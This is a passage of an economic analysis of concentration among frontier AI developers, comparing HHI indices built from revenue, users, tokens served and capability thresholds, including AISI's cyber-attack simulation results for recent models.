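OpenAI then told investors that its revenue had grown by 70 percent. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), they applied this growth to the $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. OpenAI itself does not count sales through cloud companies.

If Anthropic was still at its July figure of $65 billion, correcting OpenAI's figure from $70 billion to $50 billion moves OpenAI from slightly ahead to well behind. The correction raises the HHI only from 5,007 to 5,085, a change too small to trigger the agencies' presumption against a merger.

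The correction also affects the summer figure in the table, because the $40 billion includes cloud sales and the $50 billion does not. If the 70 percent growth started from August, OpenAI's run rate that month was about $29 billion by its own method (calculated). With Anthropic at $65 billion, the HHI would be about 5,710, within ten points of its value at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue would have fallen from 69 percent to 31 percent with almost no change in the index.

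### Booked revenue

Booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts for a period, is a better basis for market shares than a run rate. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Such filings contain audited annual accounts, though the figures for recent quarters are usually unaudited. OpenAI has filed confidentially, so its figures still come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

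OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter and nearly threefold from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The earlier OpenAI figures in the table are calculated from those growth rates. The Anthropic figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and, for 2025, from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

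| Quarter | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2025 | about 3.4 | 1.38 | 71% | about 5,900 |
| Second quarter, 2026 | about 6.7 | 11.56 | 37% | about 5,350 |
| Third quarter, 2026 | 10.0 | 16.96 | 37% | about 5,330 |

The accounts confirm that Anthropic took the lead, at least by the companies' own accounting methods, and suggest that its share has stopped rising. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by 47 percent in the third, about as fast as OpenAI's. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow further, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

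Booked revenue also makes the $70 billion figure look implausible under OpenAI's own accounting. That figure would require $5.8 billion of sales in September, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. The $50 billion figure would require $4.2 billion in September, which is still a steep rise.

### The same dollar counted two ways

Many businesses buy Anthropic's Claude models through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a marketing expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of what Microsoft earned from selling access to OpenAI's models. For each dollar of sales through a cloud company, Anthropic would therefore report a dollar and OpenAI about 20 cents. American accounting rules allow both methods,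 according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

The treatment depends on which company is the "principal", the party providing the service to the customer. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars (龙 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relaying Reuters). Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers, whereas Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on its cloud. So each company's method can be right for its own contracts, but the resulting revenues can't be compared.

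In 2025, Anthropic sold $2.16 billion, or 47 percent of its revenue, through Amazon and Google. Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid them about 16 cents per dollar of these sales. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the sales at only about $1 billion, because it started from a similar total for the fees but assumed that the cloud companies took 20 to 40 percent.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that cloud companies handled 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, and that its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, it would equal about 35 cents per dollar of the revenue they handled (calculated), though some of it probably went to other partners.

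The table shows figures for the third quarter of 2026 recalculated under different accounting treatments, assuming that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue still came through cloud companies and that OpenAI's $10 billion includes no such sales.

| Treatment of Anthropic's cloud sales | Anthropic ($ billion) | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole payment | 17.0 | Anthropic, 63% | 5,330 |
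| Subtract a 35 percent fee | 14.1 | Anthropic, 59% | 5,150 |
| Count one-fifth | 10.4 | Anthropic, 51% | 5,000 |
| Leave them out | 8.8 | OpenAI, 53% | 5,020 |

Anthropic is either 70 percent ahead of OpenAI or 12 percent behind it, and the HHI stays within a range of about 330 points.

Subtracting the fee makes the most sense for estimating how much each company can spend on research and computing power, because the cloud companies keep that money. Anthropic still has a clear lead on this basis. Counting whole payments is better for estimating how much customers rely on each company's models, but OpenAI's figure should then include Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. The investors' August estimate implies that these sales would raise OpenAI's revenue for the quarter by about 36 percent, to $13.6 billion. The index would then be about 5,060, with Anthropic still ahead. Since the April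 2026 renegotiation, though, customers who buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft no longer help pay for OpenAI's research.

### Adding Google

Leaving Google out overstates the concentration of revenue. Suppose OpenAI has a run rate of $50 billion, Anthropic $81 billion and Google an unknown amount. If Google's models earn $20 billion, the HHI is 4,150. The index falls to a minimum of about 3,460 if they earn $69 billion, then rises as Google's revenue grows. At $166 billion the index is back at 4,150, but Google has 56 percent of the three companies' revenue instead of 13 percent.

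Nobody outside the company can say where Google falls in this range. Its cloud revenue includes both payments from businesses that use its Gemini models and rent from customers who run other models on its chips. Gemini also runs inside Google's search engine, which is free to users and funded by advertisers. No accounting rule determines how much of an advertisement's price to attribute to Gemini.

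Anthropic's ties to Google make the boundary still harder to draw. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, and Google sells Claude to its own cloud customers. If a customer pays $1 for Claude and Anthropic spends 50 cents of it on Google's chips, adding Google's cloud revenue to Anthropic's revenue counts $1.50. Google's share of "AI revenue" also rises as Anthropic sells more.

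Adding a developer lowers the HHI as long as its revenue is small compared with the leaders'. Including SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would therefore reduce the HHI further, but some of them give their models away or use them mainly to improve other products.

### Why revenue might stay concentrated

In 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek) argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several firms can. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model and a small additional cost each time someone uses it, so its average cost falls as it sells more.

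Anthropic's accounts show how strong this effect can be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Computing power for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion, or 36 cents per dollar. A rival that spent the same amount on this computing power but had one-tenth of the revenue would spend $3.64 on it per dollar of revenue (calculated).

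Vipra and Korinek also point to economies of scope, since a company that has trained one general model can adapt it to law, programming or customer service more cheaply than separate companies could each train their own. Scarce talent, data and chips make entry harder still. The two economists expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier. Their 2025 follow-up, *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among the leaders too, but still warned that the market could tip toward one of them.

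A fixed cost alone doesn't keep a growing market concentrated. Suppose n equal firms compete as in Cournot's model and customers spend a total of S whatever the price. Each firm then earns S/n² before paying its fixed cost F. Firms enter until S/n² = F, so n is √(S/F). If the market becomes 100 times as large, it has room for ten times as many firms, and the HHI falls by a factor of ten.

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this reasoning fails if firms can attract customers by spending more on quality. In a simple version of his model, each buyer chooses the product with the most quality per dollar. If firm i offers quality uᵢ, its market share is

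sᵢ = 1 − (n − 1)/(uᵢ × Σ 1/uⱼ),

and it earns S × sᵢ². Quality costs F = a × u^β, where a is a constant, so one percent more quality costs about β percent more money. If all firms start equal, each of them gains from additional spending until

β × F = 2S × (n − 1)²/n³.

The left side is the cost of a small proportional improvement in quality, and the right side is the extra profit it brings. The spending F therefore grows in proportion to the market. No firm will stay unless its profit S/n² at least covers F, which requires

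(n − 1)²/n ≤ β/2.

Market size, S, has cancelled out. With a β of 3, at most three firms can survive, so the HHI can't fall below 3,333 however much customers spend. With a β of 10, at most six can survive, and the HHI can't fall below 1,667. When the market grows, the firms already in it spend the extra revenue on outdoing one another.

As in Sutton's model, spending on frontier AI has risen with sales. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, although its revenue rose fourteenfold.

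Nobody knows the value of β for AI models, because there is no agreed scale for the quality that buyers perceive. Sutton's result also assumes that a firm must pay for its own quality. A developer that trains its model on a rival's outputs, or learns its methods from departing employees, gets some quality more cheaply, which lowers the floor on concentration. The floor also limits only how many firms survive, so it is compatible with three developers overtaking each other every few months, which is close to the opposite of a local takeoff.

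### Falling prices and customers who can leave

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage. Anthropic started 2025 with a seventh of the two companies' combined revenue and was earning more than OpenAI about eighteen months later. Vipra and Korinek had described first-mover advantages as high, but said that keeping them would take continued investment.

Customers can also leave easily. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers spending far more each year, and they could cut their spending just as quickly.

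Prices have fallen too. Anthropic says a task costs about 40 percent less with its September model, Opus 5.5, than with Opus 5, and in October OpenAI released a model priced 50 percent below two of its other models. But Anthropic says it preserved its margins, so these cuts may reflect cheaper computing as much as stronger competition.

Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers. It had to pay for research out of that 85 cents, and it made an operating loss in the third quarter, so the high margin does not mean it was making monopoly profits.

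These numbers also fit poorly with the link between market share and margin in Cournot's model. A 63 percent share and an 85 percent margin would imply an elasticity of 0.74, and when elasticity is below 1, customers spend less in total as prices fall. But spending on AI has grown enormously as prices have fallen, partly because AI models have improved. Cournot's model leaves out that improvement and the research costs that the margin has to cover.

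### Revenue during a takeoff

Revenue matters to a takeoff mainly because it pays for compute. Anthropic's commitments had grown to $900.9 billion by November 2026, and it expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. A developer with a small and shrinking share of revenue would have trouble making commitments this large.

Revenue and computing power are only loosely connected, though, because investors also pay for compute. OpenAI could lose $10.9 billion in a quarter because investors were willing to cover the loss. Revenue also takes time to become computing power. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so its 2026 compute reflects what it and its investors expected in 2025. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 31 percent of the two companies' combined revenue run rate and 41 percent of their compute (calculated).

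Revenue also lags behind capability. Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code to the public in mid-2025. The tool reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group. Anthropic's total revenue passed OpenAI's several months after that. In a takeoff lasting weeks, most customers would not have changed suppliers before it ended.

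Revenue also does not reflect models that a developer keeps to itself, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 over safety concerns.

A developer could lose revenue share as a result of pulling ahead. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, so chips that serve customers are not available for research. Suppose it moved a quarter of its serving capacity to research and lost a quarter of its revenue. Based on the first-half figures, its compute for research and internal use would grow by about 10 percent. Based on the third-quarter figures, its revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to $12.7 billion. The two-firm HHI would fall from 5,330 to about 5,070, so the market would look more balanced even though the leader was putting more of its resources into extending its lead.

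## Users and tokens served

Most people who use AI assistants pay nothing for them, so they barely affect an index of revenue. OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Roughly eleven of every twelve users were on the free version. An index based on users, or on the tokens that models process for them, includes these people. It also includes Google and Meta, which a revenue index leaves out because outsiders can't separate their AI revenue from the rest of their business. Of the three kinds of concentration that Barnett distinguished, such an index comes closest to measuring concentration in the provision of AI services.

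### Counting people

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. It passed 1 billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier.

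The counts for Meta AI and the Chinese assistants are older and have probably changed a good deal since. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had 1 billion monthly users across the company's apps. In September 2025 the Chinese data firm QuestMobile estimated about 172 million monthly users for Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, and about 145 million for DeepSeek's.

OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly users, so comparing the two figures directly understates ChatGPT's lead over Gemini. Anyone who opens ChatGPT in a given week is also a monthly user, so its monthly count must be at least its weekly count of 1.2 billion and is probably well above it. If, for illustration, 60 percent of Gemini's monthly users open the app in a typical week, Gemini has 600 million weekly users, half as many as ChatGPT.

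The definition of a user matters even more. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. These people read the output of a Google language model, but many of them only wanted to search.

Query counts, like user counts, are hard to compare. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. It counts each question that triggers a web search, and it hasn't said where its figure for Google comes from or which countries and dates the comparison covers. The search-data company Ahrefs used mid-2025 data to estimate that ChatGPT's volume was about 12 percent of Google's for the kinds of things people traditionally searched for.

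The table applies several of these definitions to OpenAI and Google alone. All shares and index values are calculated.

| What the index counts | OpenAI's share | Google's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users | 55% | 45% | 5,040 |
| Weekly users of both, if 60% of Gemini's monthly users are weekly users | 67% | 33% | 5,560 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, AI Overviews' monthly users | 32% | 68% | 5,620 |
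| Search-like queries, on OpenAI's claim | 17% | 83% | 7,220 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same HHI, but OpenAI has two-thirds of the users in one and Google has two-thirds in the other.

Comscore, an audience-measurement company, counts the prompts that Americans type into seven assistants. According to Rijo, ChatGPT's share of these fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. The combined share of the other five, including Claude, rose from 13 to 20 percent. The HHI therefore fell from 5,220–5,360 in January to 3,480–3,800 in June, depending on how those five divided their share. Comscore didn't disclose its panel size or a margin of error, but a 20-point fall is large enough that some of it is probably real.

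Claude can't have had more than 20 percent of American prompts in June, although Anthropic was earning considerably more than OpenAI by then. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use Claude heavily inside their own software, and a survey of chat prompts would miss most of that use.

ChatGPT also grew from 900 million weekly users in February to 1 billion by the end of August, while its share of prompts fell. Its rivals may have grown faster, or ChatGPT's users may have started using another assistant as well.

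### One person, two assistants

When customers use several services at once, user shares become hard to interpret. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 80 use assistant A and 50 use assistant B. Thirty of them use both. The two user counts add up to 130, so A has 61.5 percent of the users and B has 38.5 percent, and the HHI is

61.5² + 38.5² ≈ 5,270.

Now suppose that everyone spends the same total time with AI assistants, and that the thirty people who use both spend 90 percent of theirs on A. A gets all the time of its 50 exclusive users and nine-tenths of the time of the other thirty, which comes to 50 + 27 = 77 percent. B gets 20 + 3 = 23 percent. The HHI for time is

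77² + 23² ≈ 6,460.

If those thirty people spend 90 percent of their time on B instead, A's share of the time is 53 percent and the HHI is about 5,020. The user counts are the same in both cases. They imply only that A has between 50 and 80 percent of the time, so the HHI for time can be anything from 5,000 to 6,800.

The thirty people who use both assistants also matter for Hirschman's question about dependence. Each of the other seventy uses only one assistant and has a personal supplier index of 10,000. Someone who splits their time 90 to 10 has an index of 8,200, which suggests almost as much dependence, but they already have an account with B and know how it works. If B became much better than A, all thirty could switch within a day, and A's share of time would fall from 77 to 50 percent without anyone opening a new account.

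User shares are a weak predictor of what would happen in a takeoff. A developer whose model suddenly became better than its rivals' could quickly gain a large share of usage from people who already had its app. A large share of users therefore gives today's leader little protection if a rival gets ahead.

Companies also multi-home, and more systematically. A firm's software can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and adjust the split when prices change. For these customers, the number of tokens each model processes is a better measure of use than the number of accounts.

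### A fall from 4,558 to 2,086

Two 2026 preprints calculate an HHI for the market in which software buys tokens. Du reports that concentration fell steeply over three years.

| Period | HHI | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | −1,343 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | −565 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | −360 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | −204 |

Over the period, OpenAI's share falls from 65 to 34 percent. DeepSeek's share rises from zero to 13 percent within eighteen months. The combined share of the four largest developers falls from about 95 to 81 percent.

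Most of the movement in the index comes from OpenAI, whose squared share falls by 3,069 points, from 4,225 to 1,156. The index falls by only 2,472 because everyone else's squared shares grow by about 600 points in total, as a few large rivals gain new customers and those OpenAI lost.

The quality of the series therefore depends on how Du arrived at 65 and 34 percent, which the paper doesn't explain. Its data section describes three sources: the prices of 318 models that OpenRouter listed on 28 March 2026, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 historical prices that Du compiled by hand. None of these contains sales or usage data. Du acknowledges in the conclusion that without data on transaction volumes the market shares are proxies, but doesn't identify the proxy.

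The published figures are at least consistent with each other. Shares of 65, 12, 10, 8 and 5 percent give an HHI of 4,558 and a CR4 of 95 percent. Shares of 34, 18, 16, 13, 10 and 9 percent give 2,086 and 81 percent. Other combinations also fit, so these may not be the shares Du used. But five or six rounded estimates per period would have been enough to produce these results, and a four-digit index can look much more precise than the shares used to calculate it.

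Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" at an index value of 2,086, using the agencies' old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold of 1,800, every value in the series is highly concentrated. This weakens the paper's argument that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent, as does the slowing decline in the index. At the latest year's pace, the index would take about another seventeen months to reach 1,800.

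The direction of the trend is still believable. In early 2023 OpenAI had few serious competitors in selling access to language models, and by 2026 it had many. ChatGPT's falling share of American prompts and Anthropic's rising revenue are also consistent with it.

### One day on OpenRouter

Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,149 for frontier-model usage on 20 July 2026, a little over half of Du's figure for early that year. Akimitsu took the shares from the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many developers through a single account. Du also drew on OpenRouter, but used its price list.

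In these rankings, usage is spread across about a dozen providers. The largest has 19 percent and no other reaches 16 percent. Akimitsu squares the share of each named provider but leaves out the rest, whose shares OpenRouter reports only as a combined figure. The true index for that day is therefore somewhat above 1,149. This omission explains little of the difference from Du's figure, because even if the remainder were 10 percent and belonged to one firm, it would add only 100 points.

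The largest firm accounts for 795 of the 937 points between the two indices, since a 34 percent share contributes 1,156 points and a 19 percent share contributes 361. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in customers than from four months of competition, though competition might account for part of it. Du's proxies are meant to cover the whole market for model services, while Akimitsu's cover people who chose a service designed to make switching easy.

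A company that has settled on one developer has little need for OpenRouter, because it can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, often at a negotiated price, or through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who chat with ChatGPT or Gemini. Its customers are mostly programmers and small software companies that want to compare models, and OpenRouter's own research has found programming and role-play among their largest uses. Many are sensitive to price, which helps explain why Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of the activity in July 2026 and American developers about 33 percent. The revenue figures don't suggest that American developers have only a third of the world market.

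OpenRouter is also small. A study it published in late 2025 with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz covered about 100 trillion tokens, most of them from roughly the previous year. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the total across Google's products at about 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026. Google processed 100 trillion tokens about every week at the earlier rate and about every day at the later one. OpenRouter's traffic has presumably grown too, but only enormous growth would make it more than a small fraction of the world's usage.

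Google's total is an imperfect yardstick because much of it comes from Google's own products. Its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use its models, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026. That is roughly 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of the total (calculated). Most of the rest presumably comes from search summaries, the Gemini app and other Google services. The API figure alone is far larger than anything OpenRouter has reported. Google also says that over 375 of its cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year, which adds up to more than 375 trillion for the year.

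Google's API traffic grew from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in October 2025 that its API was handling 6 billion a minute, close to Google's rate at the time. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing 50 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.5 quadrillion a month, including use in its own apps.

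The three companies include different things in their totals and break text into tokens differently. Their figures still suggest that a worldwide index would be very different from OpenRouter's. If Google had 40 percent of the world's tokens, its squared share alone would be 1,600, well above Akimitsu's figure for the entire market.

Akimitsu accepts that the OpenRouter data are "not a census of model use" and calls the index a proxy. The paper's main argument omits this caution when it contrasts low concentration among model developers with high concentration among their suppliers. The contrast with the monopoly in chip-making machines would hold after almost any correction to the index value of 1,149, but the claim that the model market falls below the agencies' threshold of 1,800 is much less certain.

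### Twenty developers, two countries

Akimitsu gives two other indices for models, both calculated from the number of releases in Epoch AI's database. Each new frontier model counts once toward its developer's share, regardless of how many people use it.

By developer, the index was about 490 in 2025, roughly what 20 equal-sized firms would produce. This probably makes the field look more open than it is. The sample defines the frontier generously, with 164 models for that year, and a developer that releases a dozen modest models gets twelve times the share of one that releases a single outstanding model.

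The index by developers' country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. It can be much higher than the index by developer because a country's share combines the shares of all its developers. If twenty equal developers are divided evenly between two countries, the index is 500 by developer and 5,000 by country. The index by country is the relevant one if governments can direct their developers.

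The 2026 figure is provisional, as Akimitsu notes, because it covers only the 23 models released through July. The smallness of the sample has a large effect. An index of 5,539 fits a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries:

(16² + 6² + 1²)/23² = 293/529 ≈ 0.5539.

The index would be 5,198 if one of the sixteen releases had come from the country with six, and 5,955 if one of the six had come from the country with sixteen. A single release can therefore move the index by 300 to 400 points, several times the rise that the agencies look for in a merger.

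Small samples also push the index up on average, because chance makes the shares more unequal than they would be over a longer period. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, so the index by country was between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 were divided among countries (calculated). If the underlying shares stayed the same and only 23 models came out, the expected index would be about 260 points higher. Sample size therefore leaves more than 1,000 points of the increase unexplained, so the field may really have narrowed. The full-year count will be a much better test.

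China accounted for 48 percent of model releases in 2025 and the United States for 41 percent, although American developers had the strongest models. The number of releases is a poor guide to who leads because it does not measure the quality of the best models.

OpenRouter's figures give a similar index by country, about 5,450 points from shares of 66 and 33 percent. The agreement with 5,539 is partly a coincidence, because OpenRouter's index measures what a particular group of programmers used in July and the other measures how many models each country's developers released. The index will usually be above 4,000 for any measure that two countries dominate.

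### Cheap tokens and strong ones

A company's share of tokens served counts every token equally, whatever its price. Du found that prices for input tokens, the ones a model reads, ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million in March 2026, a 15,000-fold difference. One company can therefore serve most of the world's tokens with models that do simple work such as sorting emails, while another serves far fewer tokens to customers with much harder problems.

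Suppose developer A serves 900 billion tokens at $0.10 per million and developer B serves 100 billion at $10 per million. A earns $90,000 and B earns $1 million.

| Measure | A's share | B's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 90% | 10% | 8,200 |
| Revenue | 8% | 92% | 8,490 |

The index is high on both measures, but A dominates one and B the other. Anyone asking which developer was more likely to pull ahead would want to know what B's model could do, yet B looks unimportant in a count of tokens.

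Weighting tokens by price helps only partly, because price is an unreliable guide to ability. DeepSeek's R1 launched in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15. Price weighting would make one o1 token count as much as 27 R1 tokens. Yet R1 was close to the best American models in users' votes at the time, and Du attributes o1's higher price to market power rather than cost. A price-weighted index would therefore have underrated DeepSeek when it mattered most to competition among developers.

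Token counts also depend on how many tokens a model uses per task. Reasoning models use many more because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A developer whose model takes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem gains share over one whose model solves it in 2,000, even if the customer gets the same answer. Using fewer tokens per task would be an advantage in a takeoff, but it lowers a developer's share by this measure unless customers respond by using the model more.

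Free access skews the figures further. Since 9 October 2026, free accounts in the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, Google's lightest model, according to Rijo. Consumers need a paid subscription to use the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Most of Gemini's billion users have therefore probably never used Argon, the model that matters most for Google's position in the race.

Token counts can also understate demand when capacity is limited. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Argon drew far heavier use than Gemini 3 even though Google had limited capacity to run it. When a developer can't serve everyone who wants its model, its share of tokens depends on how many chips it has assigned to customers, so it can lose share while demand for its model is rising.

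### Tokens that no customer sees

The tokens most relevant to a takeoff may be those developers use for their own work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used Argon to ship 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal. That is the company's own estimate, and it covers work on existing products. Developers also use their models for AI research, where gains could speed up development of the next model.

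Public usage data reveal almost nothing about the work AI models do for their own developers. OpenRouter records only what its customers request, and Comscore only what its panel types. Google's figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens is a single total, so outsiders can't tell how much employee use it includes, if any. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the scale. At most 29 percent of what it spent in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and on computing power for training, research and internal use went to producing tokens that customers paid for (calculated). The rest includes whatever Claude did for Anthropic's researchers, but also training runs, which aren't token use in the ordinary sense.

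Even if developers published their internal token use, a very large research effort might barely show up in it. If 20,000 copies of a model worked on AI research around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second, they would write about 2.6 trillion tokens in 30 days. If they also read 50 tokens for every one they wrote, the total would be about 130 trillion, or 4 percent of the monthly volume Google was processing in May 2026. A developer could therefore add a research workforce larger than any laboratory's human staff and raise its share of the world's tokens by a few percentage points at most.

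A developer's strongest model may process few tokens for anyone outside the company. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai called its strongest frontier model, and at first released it only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. While access is this limited, the model adds almost nothing to Google's share of users or tokens.

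## The first developer past a capability threshold

A model may have a capability that no other model has, even if only a few outsiders can use it. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. That month the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network. Within weeks OpenAI had a model that could do the same.

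A capability threshold is a level at which a model can do something important that weaker models can't do at all. The only developer past a threshold has a small version of the lead that a local takeoff requires, but concentration indices based on compute, revenue or usage barely change when a developer gains that lead.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the simulation is a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

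The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

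OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later, AISI reported that it had finished the first simulation in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the first simulation in three of ten runs and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview in six of ten. That checkpoint was also the first model to finish the second simulation, which it did in three of ten runs.

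### Counting the developers past the bar

Giving every developer past a threshold an equal share, and everyone else none, turns the threshold into a concentration index. With n developers past it, the index is 10,000/n, as for any n equal firms.

This threshold index was 10,000 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sixteen days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it fell to 5,000. A third developer would lower it to 3,333 and a fourth to 2,500.

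An index of computing power could not have moved nearly as much in that time. If Anthropic's compute had been growing fourfold a year while the other four developers' compute stayed the same, it would have grown by about 6 percent in sixteen days, and Anthropic's share of the five developers' total would have risen from 19.4 to 20.4 percent. The HHI would have fallen from 2,219 to about 2,213. Even Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's chips, which came after GPT-5.5 had passed the test, moved the index by only 130 or 140 points.

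Market shares change only as fast as chips, sales or users do, but at a capability threshold a small difference in ability can decide whether a model fails or succeeds. If a model must complete all of the 32 steps and has the same probability p of completing each, its chance of finishing is p³². That is about 1 percent if p is 0.87, 27 percent if p is 0.96 and 52 percent if p is 0.98. The real steps differ in difficulty, but the same effect can make steady progress look like a sudden new ability. The small innovations that Hanson expected are therefore enough to put one developer alone past a threshold for a while.

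The threshold index depends heavily on where one sets the bar. The values below use AISI's results from May.

| Bar | Developers past it | Threshold index |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the first simulation at least once in ten runs | Anthropic, OpenAI | 5,000 |
| Finished the first simulation in at least half of ten runs | Anthropic | 10,000 |
| Finished the second simulation at least once in ten runs | Anthropic | 10,000 |

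Luck also matters when each model has only ten runs. A model with a 20 percent chance of finishing a run fails all ten about 11 percent of the time, and if GPT-5.5 had failed all ten, the index would have stayed at 10,000. The gap between six completions and three is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time (calculated).

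The index also counts only developers whose models someone has tested and reported on. If another developer had an equally capable model in its laboratory in April, the true value was never 10,000.

### How long leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, which gives a longer record of lead changes than a single test. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

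The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of this record. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both could be true, and both suggest that another year-long lead is unlikely soon unless the way developers make progress changes.

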